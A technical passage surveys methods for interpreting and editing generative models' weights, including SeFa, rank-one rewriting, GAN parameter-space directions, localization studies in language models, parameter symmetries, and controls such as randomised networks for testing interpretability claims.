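Eigenvectors are a poor way to choose between directions with nearly equal gains. Suppose a layer has two latent variables and four outputs, with the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every direction then has a gain of 2, so SeFa has no basis for choosing among them.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can still choose between the original variables and the diagonals, because statistical independence is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. In this example, an output's weight for the first variable gives no information about its weight for the second, so the original variables are independent. The values along the two diagonals are dependent, because an output with a non-zero value on one always has a zero on the other. ICA would therefore pick the original variables.

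Zhang and Schomaker applied ICA to the first layer's weights in DiverGAN and required the directions to be at right angles to each other. They found directions for rotation, size and background in birds, and for pose, hair and smile in faces. The rotation and pose directions were the same as SeFa's. In their examples, SeFa's smile direction also changed the pose, while theirs preserved the pose better.

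People compared the two methods' smile and hair edits on 100 faces and more often judged the ICA edits to be more accurate. However, the test covered only two attributes and used faces that had already passed a check for image quality. There is also no strong reason to expect ICA to separate visual features in general, because it makes the weights independent across the layer's outputs, whereas smiles and poses vary across images.

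Neither method kept the background stable, so Zhang and Schomaker adjusted their directions with an extra loss that compares the edited image with the original. This helped, but the adjusted directions no longer come from the weights alone.

### Attention weights in diffusion models

Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, transfer the idea to diffusion models. They use self-attention layers, in which each position of a feature map collects information from the others. Such a layer has three weight matrices, for queries, keys and values, and the directions are the top eigenvectors of

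C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

This is the same as stacking the three matrices, as SeFa does with StyleGAN's layers. The change in a GAN's first layer is exactly α·An, but the change in an attention layer also depends on the current image. To remove this dependence, Anand and colleagues assume that the values inside the model are roughly uncorrelated and have equal variance in the early steps of generation. They also drop some terms. They derive W_V·W_Vᵀ, but C contains W_VᵀW_V, which has the same eigenvalues and usually different eigenvectors, so the formula needs checking before anyone reuses it.

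The method needs no sample images and took 3 seconds, while four others took between 79 seconds and a day. In 105 test edits of faces, it also scored highest on how well the change matched the intended one, at 0.75 compared with 0.65 for the next best.

### Giving a direction a name

The factorisation gives each eigenvector's gain but doesn't describe what the eigenvector does, so someone has to find that out by latent traversal, as with GANSpace. Shen and Zhou built an interface with sliders for this purpose. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that directions found in diffusion models by PCA and similar methods are also interpreted by manual inspection.

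How many directions turn out to have a meaning depends on the layers. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions from three groups of layers in five generators:

| Training images | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12/12 | 26/26 | 38/50 |
| Cats | 14/15 | 21/28 | 47/50 |
| Cars | 10/10 | 16/22 | 22/34 |
| Churches | 15/15 | 18/26 | 48/50 |
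| Streetscapes | 9/9 | 12/18 | 15/36 |

The caption almost certainly has the two numbers the wrong way round. According to the caption, the first number counts directions that obviously change the image, and the second counts those with a meaning. For the last layers of the streetscape generator, that would mean 36 directions have a meaning but only 15 obviously change the image.

With the numbers swapped, only 61 of the 250 directions from the first layers had an obvious effect, but people found a meaning in 60 of them. In the last layers, 220 had an obvious effect and people found a meaning in 170. So a high-ranked direction may not produce a visible change, especially in the first layers. The study did not include random directions for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these meanings people would have found anyway.

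Looking at 50 directions is far less work than labelling thousands of images to find one. But a name given to a direction after looking at a few images can be wrong, because the later layers may turn the same change in the first layer into different changes in the image. Härkönen and colleagues found that a direction in BigGAN that makes the picture bluer can mean winter in some categories and night in others.

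## Reading and editing weights in later layers

Weights in the first layer multiply latent variables, which a researcher can set directly, but a weight in layer 7 multiplies a channel computed by the six layers before it. The weight alone doesn't show what that channel represents, so interpreting it requires knowing which activations usually reach the layer. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from those activations and treats each later layer as a memory whose entries researchers can look up and change.

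### Keys and values

Take a convolutional layer that receives 512 channels and produces 256, using filters of 3 by 3 positions. At any one position, the 512 incoming values form a vector k, the key. The layer turns this key into a 3 by 3 patch with 256 channels, or 2,304 numbers in all, which form the value v. If the layer's weights are arranged as a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, then

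v = Wk

The layer adds up patches from neighbouring positions where they overlap. The computation is the same as in any convolution, but here the key describes what is at a position and the value describes what to draw there. In a StyleGAN2 trained on churches, positions that match the same key tend to show similar things in different images. To see what a value produces, Bau and colleagues set the features at all other positions to zero and run the remaining layers.

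This works only if a patch looks much the same when rendered without its neighbours. Bau and colleagues used FID to compare patches rendered alone with crops from complete images. They concluded that layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layers 4 and higher of Progressive GAN are the most suitable.

If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, a matrix could store their values without error. But 512 channels leave room for only 512 such keys. Real keys overlap, so the best matrix is the one with the smallest total error:

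W₀ = the matrix W with the lowest sum of ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

In *Rewriting Generative Networks*, a talk about the same work, Bau (2020) hypothesizes that trained layers store associations in this way.

### Changing one entry

Suppose the key k\* should produce a new value v\*. The edited matrix W₁ must satisfy W₁k\* = v\* exactly, while keeping the total error for the old keys and values as small as possible. The solution is

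W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ

d = C⁻¹k\*

Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / (d · k\*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys, which records how the incoming channels vary together. The change Λdᵀ has rank one, so each of its rows is a multiple of d. It can alter every weight in the layer, but it leaves the output unchanged for any key perpendicular to d.

In the simplest example, W₀ and C are both the identity matrix, so every key initially produces itself. To make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 1), the formulas give d = (1, 0) and Λ = (−1, 1):

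```
W1 = | 1  0 |  +  | -1  0 |  =  | 0  0 |
     | 0  1 |     |  1  0 |     | 1  1 |
```

The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1) as before.

Now suppose that the two channels tend to be active together, so that C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5s elsewhere. The formula then gives a different matrix:

```
W1 = | 0  0.5 |
     | 1  0.5 |
```

This edit does change the output for (0, 1), but averaged over the keys that actually occur, the squared change is 25% smaller than with the first edit. C therefore matters, and computing it requires running the generator and recording its activations, so the method uses more than the weights.

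However, the formula doesn't depend on the memory hypothesis. We get the same W₁ if we look for the edit that changes the layer's usual outputs least, whatever those outputs represent. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training stored separate associations in the layer.

Real layers also include steps such as normalisation and ReLUs, so Bau and colleagues cannot calculate Λ directly. They keep the direction d and find Λ by gradient descent. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the same approach to image classifiers, for example to make a network treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones.

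### Hats, spires and watermarks

Bau and colleagues built an interface in which the user supplies the new value by copying part of one generated image and pasting it into another, for example a hat onto a horse's head. The user then marks similar places in a few more images to determine d. Applying the change takes about eight seconds. After one edit, the generator put hats on horses in many poses, although the training photographs contained no horses with hats.

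They measured three other edits on 10,000 images each. The table shows how often the edit worked and, in brackets, how much the rest of the image changed according to LPIPS (lower is better):

| What the edit may change | Faces that smile | Dome pixels changed to spires | Dome pixels changed to trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 84.4% (0.04) | 92.0% (0.02) | 48.7% (0.03) |
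| One layer, any direction | 90.9% (0.30) | 80.7% (0.29) | 41.3% (0.45) |
| All weights | 85.8% (0.40) | 41.2% (0.36) | 10.2% (0.31) |

Restricting the edit kept the side effects small in all three cases. The smile result is modest because 78.4% of the faces already smiled before the edit. The spire result may be overstated, because it was measured by counting the dome pixels that a segmentation network labeled "building" after the edit, so a dome replaced by a plain wall would also have counted. The spire edit also had rank ten, compared with rank one for the tree edit.

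A fourth experiment compares rewriting with switching units off. The church generator sometimes draws watermarks like those on stock photographs. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten images, found the units most closely associated with it, and set them to zero. They then used one image from which this had successfully removed the watermark as the target for a rank-one edit. These are the watermarks they counted in 1,000 images:

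| | Middle of the image | Bottom of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 units to zero also began to distort the buildings, while the rank-one edit changed little else. This is probably because d can combine many channels in different proportions, so the edit can respond to text without disabling any channel completely.

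### Reversing the reflections

A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens draws bright reflections on tables when there are windows in the room. Bau and colleagues reversed this relationship with one rank-one change to one layer:

1. They generated 15 kitchens in two versions, with windows and without, by switching window units on and off.
2. A user marked the places away from the windows where the reflected light differed.
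3. For each layer in turn, they searched for weights that made these places dark when there were windows and bright when there were none. Every ten steps, they reduced the change to rank one.
4. They kept the layer with the lowest remaining error, which was layer 6.

In the edited generator, adding windows makes the reflections dimmer. Bau and colleagues show this in example images but don't report how often the edit works in new kitchens. The experiment also doesn't test the formula d = C⁻¹k\*, because the direction came from the search itself.

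In his talk, Bau lists putting a door in the sky above a roof as a difficult case for rewriting rules. Inserting door units there in GAN Dissection also had almost no effect.

### Searching the weights for visible effects

Bau and colleagues begin with a change that the user wants. Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, look for changes that nobody has specified. They keep the latent vector fixed and move the generator's weights θ along a direction ξ:

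new weights = θ + t·ξ

The number t sets the strength of the edit. Because a generator has millions of weights, each edit changes only one convolutional layer. The paper compares four ways to find 64 directions in that layer.

The baseline uses singular value decomposition, which splits the layer's weight matrix into separate patterns, each with its own strength. Each direction strengthens or weakens one pattern. The baseline is the closest equivalent here to factorising the first layer because it needs only the weights.

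The optimisation-based method learns combinations of these strengths. A second network receives two images, one from the original generator and one from the edited generator, and predicts which of the 64 directions was used and how far the weights moved. Training adjusts the directions and this network together, so it favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

The spectrum-based method looks for the weight changes that alter the image most. It computes the Hessian of the squared LPIPS distance, a matrix that describes how fast the distance grows as the weights move away from their trained values, and uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as editing directions. SeFa also looks for the largest change, but measures it in the first layer's output instead of the finished image.

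A hybrid method runs the optimisation using only combinations of these eigenvectors.

Someone then has to look at sample images for all 64 directions and name the useful ones, which takes a few minutes. Cherepkov and colleagues did this for the fourth layer of a StyleGAN2 trained on horses:

| Method | Effects they could name |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Thickness |
| Optimisation-based | Thickness, rotation, distance between legs |
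| Spectrum-based | Thickness, rotation, head size, body-to-head proportion, vertical shift |
| Hybrid | Thickness, rotation, distance between legs, body-to-head proportion, head rotation, belly size |

The best method gave only six named effects from 64 directions. The method that used weights alone found one, and it badly damaged the images in the published examples. The comparison covers one layer of one generator, and the inventors of the other three methods judged the results. Still, it suggests that weights are a poorer guide in later layers unless one also examines how the network uses them.

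Other directions changed nose length in a face generator and wheel size in a car generator. All four methods found a wheel-size direction, so Cherepkov and colleagues adjusted t so that the largest wheels were the same size for each method, then computed FID from 50,000 images at each step. The weights-only direction had the worst FID, and none of the other three was clearly best. FID rose much faster when the wheels shrank than when they grew, probably because the training photographs include cars with large wheels but none without wheels.

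To check for side effects, Cherepkov and colleagues averaged the change at each pixel over 1,600 latent vectors and 20 edit strengths. The nose direction mainly changed the nose. It also slightly changed the eyes and mouth because, they explain, a very long nose overlaps these areas.

### Whether latent changes could do the same

Cherepkov and colleagues say that changing the latent vector cannot produce these effects. To test this, they searched for a shift h that makes the original generator imitate the edited one, by minimising

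mean over z of ‖G(z + h) − G_edited(z)‖²

They tried this with shifts in z, in w and in the activations just before the edited layer. None reproduced the larger wheels properly.

The test is severely restrictive because it allows only one h for all images. For example, a generator might have one latent variable, the wheel size, so that G(z) = z. An edit that makes all wheels 20% larger gives G_edited(z) = 1.2z. The original generator can produce every edited car if it receives 1.2z instead of z, but no single shift h turns z into 1.2z for every car.

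The same problem arises inside the network. Changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔW·k to the layer's output, where k is the key at each position, while a fixed shift in the activations adds the same amount whatever the image contains. The result shows that these edits differ from ordinary latent directions. Showing that no latent vector can produce the edited images would require searching for a separate vector for each image and failing to find one.

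### What a successful edit proves

The reflection edit shows that changing layer 6 is enough to reverse the reflections. It does not show that layer 6 is the only place where the generator stores the relationship, or even the main one. Suppose three layers pass on information about windows, each multiplying it by a number:

brightness of the reflection = a · b · c · window

If a, b and c are all 1, making any one of them −1 reverses the reflection. The three edits would work equally well, and none would show that its location is special. Choosing the layer with the lowest error doesn't solve this, because that layer may just be the easiest to change. Publishing the error for every layer would at least show whether layer 6 stood out.

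The best evidence on this question comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the name of the fact's subject, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then changed the facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one edit based on the same idea of keys and values.

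Tracing added almost nothing to predictions of which edits would succeed, although it should predict success if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But with other editing methods and tasks, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

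Tracing can still be a rough guide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle layers, at the last word piece of the subject's name. The best layers for editing did not exactly match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

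Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared edits at the supposed location of a behaviour with edits at random locations. Earlier research had linked truthful answers to 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, the random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole network did. They conclude that a successful edit alone provides "little to no evidence" of where a behaviour is encoded.

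Rank-one edits are also related to interventions on activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that if replacing activations along one direction changes a fact in a language model, there is also a rank-one weight edit that changes the layer's output in the same way at that word. The weight edit is permanent and applies to every other word too, but its existence adds little evidence beyond the intervention itself. It can also have the same faults, such as working through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

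### When the location does matter

Researchers can test more directly where a model stores information if they choose the location in advance. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group. They then applied three methods for making a model forget information and checked which weights each method changed.

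The score is 0.5 if a method changes the right weights no more than the others, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. In the smaller model, the method that best suppressed email addresses scored only 0.515. A method that was told the correct weights scored 0.915, yet it did only slightly better when judged by the edited model's answers. An edit can therefore succeed while largely missing the weights that store the information.

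The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's details and asked again about the supposedly forgotten ones. The method that was given the correct weights to edit leaked the fewest email addresses, although the best ordinary method leaked equally little for phone and licence numbers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a possible reason location could matter. If an edit only blocks the step that extracts a fact, the fact remains in the model's activations, and someone may find another way to extract it.

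These results may not carry over to image generators. In many language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so one layer can easily override another. Progressive GAN has no running total. A similar experiment could settle this by training a generator to draw hats on horses while allowing only chosen weights to change, then removing the hats with a rank-one edit at each layer. If the edit works equally well in layers whose weights were held fixed during that training, its success is not evidence of where the generator stored the hats.

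## Checking whether a finding belongs to the model or the method

Several methods can measure the same generator correctly and still seem to contradict each other. A made-up generator with two latent variables, two units and a single output value is enough to show this:

r₁ = ReLU(3·z₁ + z₂ + 6)

r₂ = ReLU(3·z₁ + 6)

x = r₁ − r₂

Both latent variables lie between −1 and 1. The sums inside the ReLUs never fall below 2, so the ReLUs change nothing. The two 3·z₁ terms then cancel, and the output is simply x = z₂. A researcher who doesn't know this might try four methods:

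| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight size (root of the summed squares) | z₁ ranks first, with 4.24 against 1 for z₂ |
| Latent traversal | Moving z₁ changes nothing |
| Factorising the first weights | The top direction is about (0.986, 0.169), which moves x by only 0.169 per step |
| Ablating r₁ | x = −3·z₁ − 6, so the output now depends on z₁ |

All four results are correct. z₁ has a much larger effect on the first layer than z₂. The top direction changes that layer by 4.30 per step, more than any other direction. The direction at right angles to it changes the layer by only 0.70 but moves the output by 0.986. Weight size and factorisation measure only the first layer, so neither accounts for the subtraction that comes afterwards.

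Traversal measures only the output, so it correctly shows that z₁ has no effect there but doesn't show that both units respond strongly to z₁. Ablating r₁ produces a different network, in which r₁ is always zero. This correctly shows that the normal output needs r₁, but the ablated network's output depends on z₁ only because r₁ no longer cancels the 3·z₁ in r₂.

Correlations would mislead here too, because the generator needs both r₁ and r₂, but r₁ has a correlation of only 0.32 with the output and r₂ is uncorrelated with it.

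Šegedin and Beguš argue that we can interpret the relative sizes of first-layer weights directly because the latent variables all vary on the same scale. The two variables in this example have identical ranges, so a shared scale is not enough to justify this.

Training might not avoid such a network, because the discriminator receives only x and could not distinguish this generator from a simpler one, x = ReLU(z₂ + 1) − 1, for which all four methods would point to z₂. A result can therefore depend on which of many equivalent networks training produced. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its behaviour the same. Two of these changes matter for the methods discussed here, as does a related one that rotates the latent vector.

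### Rescaling a unit

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. As a result, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026).

This can reverse a ranking by weight size. Take the generator

x = ReLU(3·z₁ + 3) + ReLU(z₂ + 1)

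in which z₁ has the larger weight, 3 against 1. Rescaling the second unit with α = 10 gives

x = ReLU(3·z₁ + 3) + 0.1·ReLU(10·z₂ + 10)

Now z₂ has the larger weight, 10 compared with 3, although every output is the same. The top direction found by factorisation also switches from z₁ to z₂. Latent traversal and setting a unit to zero each give the same result for both versions.

If one latent variable has larger weights than another into every channel, rescaling the channels cannot change which variable ranks higher. One could check whether this holds for the word codes and noise variables of ciwGAN. Alternatively, one can divide each unit's incoming weights by the standard deviation of that unit's values over many latent vectors, which gives the same answer for every rescaled version of the network. Neither approach accounts for cancellation. In the first example, z₁ has the larger weight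 into both units but no effect on the output.

Other changes to a ReLU network's weights, besides rescaling and reordering units, can also preserve its function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes redundancies that arise only when layers are combined. It includes networks in which the function of each pair of neighbouring layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights.

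### Rotating the latent vector

Many image generators receive independent Gaussian latent variables. A cloud of such vectors looks the same from every direction, so rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. If a generator computes x = z₂, another that computes

x = 0.71·z₁ + 0.71·z₂

produces exactly the same distribution of outputs. In one generator, a single variable controls the output, and in the other, two variables share control equally. The discriminator has no reason to prefer either. Härkönen and colleagues conclude that the axes of z are equivalent to random directions, so studying single variables in such a generator makes little sense without some further constraint.

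SeFa's directions and those that researchers find with labels rotate along with the weights, so they still produce the same changes in the image. A claim about a numbered variable, such as "z₁₁ controls smiling", no longer holds after the rotation.

The speech generators use uniform noise between −1 and 1, and a rotation does change its distribution. The mixture above could reach 1.41 instead of 1, and values near zero would be more common than values near the ends. But this makes individual variables only slightly special, because more complicated rearrangements of uniform noise still leave its distribution unchanged. The Q-network constrains the word codes much more strongly, although which code gets which word is still arbitrary.

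### Mixing the channels

The ciwGAN that Šegedin and Beguš examined has no activation function after its first layer. Suppose M is any invertible matrix that mixes the channels in the same way at every time step. If W and b are the first layer's weights and bias and F holds the next layer's filters, one can replace them with

W → M·W, b → M·b, F → F·M⁻¹

The next layer undoes the mixing, and every latent vector produces the same sound as before.

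Here is a made-up example with four channels and two weight columns. The mixing computes s = (channel 1 + channel 2 − channel 3 − channel 4) / 4, then adds s to channels 1 and 3 and subtracts it from channels 2 and 4.

| | Column from word 1 | Column from word 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| After mixing | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 0.71 |

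The change leaves s the same, so the next layer can compute s and reverse the change. Swapping the additions and subtractions would give a correlation of −0.71 instead. Mixing the 1,024 channels in a suitable way could give the 12 vowel columns almost any pattern of correlations without changing any output.

Mixing would also change what each group of 64 channels contains. Channels 641 to 704 would contain a mixture from all the groups, so keeping only those would probably no longer produce pure hiss. Feeding whole weight matrices or whole columns to the convolutional layers is more robust, because those layers receive M·W instead of W, undo the mixing, and produce the same sound.

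A ReLU rules out most mixing of units. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) looked for all the matrices whose effect before an activation function can be undone by another matrix after it. Every invertible matrix qualifies when there is no activation function, but with a ReLU the only ones that qualify are those that reorder the units, rescale them by positive factors, or both.

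This may explain why single units match human concepts better than random mixtures do. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated one layer of an image classifier with ReLUs, and the layer's units then matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the comparison on classifiers without an activation function at the point they examined, and rotation did not reduce the share of interpretable units there. Labels for single units are therefore easier to justify after a ReLU than after ciwGAN's first layer.

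### What training may favour

The symmetries show which changes to the weights leave the function the same, but training may still be more likely to produce some versions of a network than others, perhaps those with small weights. The squares of all the weights and biases add up to 93 in the four-method example and to 4 in ReLU(z₂ + 1) − 1, so a penalty on large weights would favour the simpler network.

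Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far such a preference determines a network's representations. They compared how similarly networks with one hidden layer represent different inputs. Two networks with exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and adding units allowed more variation, up to a limit. But under certain conditions, the version with the smallest weights can have only one pattern. In that pattern, features that contribute nothing to the function disappear, and the others count in proportion to their contribution.

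Something similar applies to the mixing of channels. A version with the smallest possible weights would fix the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. It would leave the channels free to rotate, because a rotation changes neither the total size of the weights nor any angle. So if training keeps ciwGAN's weights small, the vowel correlations are much less arbitrary than the channel groups. (The mean of each column can change under rotation, but this should matter little with 1,024 channels.)

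Training may favour small weights even without a penalty. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squared sizes of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights constant. If both start small, they stay roughly balanced. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, do not follow this rule exactly and might also favour individual channels.

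Normalisation changes which versions are equivalent:

- Batch normalisation divides each unit by its standard deviation over a batch of examples. It cancels any rescaling of the unit's incoming weights, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. The overall size of a unit's weights then has no meaning, though the relative sizes of its weights for different latent variables still do.
- StyleGAN normalises each channel with statistics from the current image. The next layer has fixed weights, so it cannot undo a mixing of channels before this step.
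- Progressive GAN divides all the channels at one position by the same number, which depends on their sizes. Rescaling one channel therefore affects all the others, and a simple change to the outgoing weights no longer compensates for it.

### Untrained and shuffled weights

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide understanding a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. They point out that networks do not naturally split into their architectural components, such as single neurons or layers. A method can therefore produce neat descriptions of parts that have no special role, and only testing the descriptions would reveal this.

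One test is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so they found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

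To avoid similar errors with neural networks, the paper proposes scoring a finding on many randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

An apparent finding about the language model BERT failed this test. At every layer, a simple classifier could use the activations to tell positive from negative film reviews clearly better than by guessing. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The information may still be in BERT, but there is no good evidence that training put it there, since random layers can pass on information that was already in the words.

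The time steps of WaveGAN's feature map line up with the output even before training, so the generator did not learn this alignment.

How one randomises the weights also matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that are rarely active. In many settings, features from language models with random weights got explanation scores similar to those from trained models. By the standard measures, models whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained models more than the original untrained models did. A control should therefore preserve the size of the trained weights where possible.

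However, the random and trained models differed in a way the average scores did not capture. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few word pieces, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular word pieces in later layers. When random and trained models score alike, the score may be too crude to detect what training changed.

For SeFa, one can estimate the result for random weights without running anything. If the weights in Progressive GAN's first layer, with its 8,192 outputs and 512 latent variables, were independent random numbers, the largest and smallest gains would have a ratio of about

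(√8192 + √512) / (√8192 − √512) = 1.67

The top direction would have about 1.25 times the typical gain. If a trained layer's gains are no more spread out than this, their ranking is probably noise. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix and factorising it again gives a similar baseline that also preserves the distribution of the weights.

Passing these checks is not enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes tests with randomised weights and shuffled training labels as necessary but not sufficient for methods that explain predictions. Weight size easily passes such a check because it changes when the weights change, but it still ranks z₁ first in the four-method example.

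### Random parts of equal size

Comparing a method's result with zero overstates how well the method works if almost any choice would have had some effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had one component kept at or close to random values. The restricted and ordinary versions scored 0.87 and 0.90 respectively for interpretability, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing a language model's behaviour by editing features.

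Another test used artificial activations created from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Tests with a known answer are useful for generators too, because they reveal errors that a plausible image or sound would hide.

For SeFa, a fair control would use random directions, scaled so that each step changes the first layer by the same amount. Otherwise the top directions have an advantage because their gain is larger. In the four-method example, the top direction moves the output by 0.039 for each unit of change in the first layer, while the direction at right angles to it moves the output by 1.41.

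Random mixtures of channels would make a good control for ciwGAN's channel groups. Without any new training, one could rotate the 1,024 channels at random, undo the rotation in the next layer, and repeat the experiment with groups of 64. If the rotated groups separate hiss from vowels just as often, the original channels have no special role.

### Several training runs

Results can differ between trained generators, as they did for Beguš's ciwGANs. Comparing generators is hard because channel 300 in one has no connection with channel 300 in another. Godfrey and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different random starting weights, then joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When they reordered and rescaled the units at the join, the loss of accuracy stayed below about 10% at most layers, but a full linear map did clearly better, so the units of the two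 networks are not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

Results that do not depend on numbering, such as whether each word code's matrix produces its word, are easier to compare. A few runs still leave much uncertainty, though. If an effect appears in five out of five trained generators, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for how often it appears is only about 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

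### Activations that later layers have received before

In the four-method example, r₁ and r₂ never differ by more than 1. Ablating r₁ makes them differ by 6 on average, so the result describes how the output layer responds to inputs it never otherwise receives.

A better replacement value does not solve this. The mean of r₁ is 6, and setting r₁ to 6 gives x = −3·z₁, which still depends on the wrong variable. Another common remedy, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), is to resample activations from other inputs. If r₁ comes from another latent vector z′ while r₂ stays the same, the output is

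x = 3·(z′₁ − z₁) + z′₂

This can be as large as 7, even though each unit's own value is normal. Taking both units from z′ gives x = z′₂, which correctly shows that the two units together pass on z₂.

The comparison with natural activations that Grant and colleagues recommend should therefore cover the joint values of several units as well as the values of individual units. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also cites evidence that the effects of replacing activations get mixed up with interactions between components, increasingly so as the replacement moves further from the original, so small interventions are a useful check on large ones.

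### Labels fixed in advance

A stricter test of SeFa's directions than Shen and Zhou's user study would be to write down a name for each direction, generate new images, and ask other people which feature changed. They would choose from a fixed list that includes "no clear change". The test should also include random directions, using the same list, and the raters should not know whether a direction is random or from SeFa.

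Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a unit's label on data that played no part in choosing it.

If a researcher tests 100 latent variables that have no effect, about five will pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests gives 0.0005, which makes even one false result unlikely. The formula for random networks requires at least 1,999 networks to reach p = 0.0005, so it is often more practical to use a few tests to choose one or two candidates and then examine those on new outputs.

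### Claims and what would refute them

The table lists common claims about generators, each with a suitable control. Before running each control, the researcher should decide how large a difference would count as meaningful.

| Claim | Method | Control | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This latent variable has a large effect on the output | Weight size | Move each variable within its training range | The output changes no more than it does for a typical variable |
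| This latent variable controls [s] | Latent traversal | Move other variables equally far; use a listener who doesn't know which one moved | [s] appears or disappears equally often |
| This direction changes only the pose | Factorising the first weights | Use new images and a fixed list of features | Raters regularly notice other changes, or no change in pose |
| This unit marks windows | IoU | Score the unit against segmentations of other images | The score is equally high |
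| These units are needed to draw trees | Ablation | Ablate random units that are equally active; use joint values that occur normally | Equally many trees disappear with random units, or the trees remain with normal values |
| This weight matrix contains a word | Feeding weights to the convolutional layers | Shuffle the matrix's channels; use a listener who doesn't know the word | The listener recognises the word equally often |
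| Similar vowels have similar weights | Correlating weight columns | Shuffle the vowel labels; train several generators | The match is no better than with shuffled labels, or does not recur in other generators |
| These channels have a special role in producing /s/ | Setting the other channels to zero | Rotate the channels and undo the rotation in the next layer | Groups of rotated channels isolate the hiss equally well |
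| This layer is the main place where a relationship is stored | Editing weights | Search for equally small edits in other layers | Edits elsewhere work equally well, which removes the evidence for this location |
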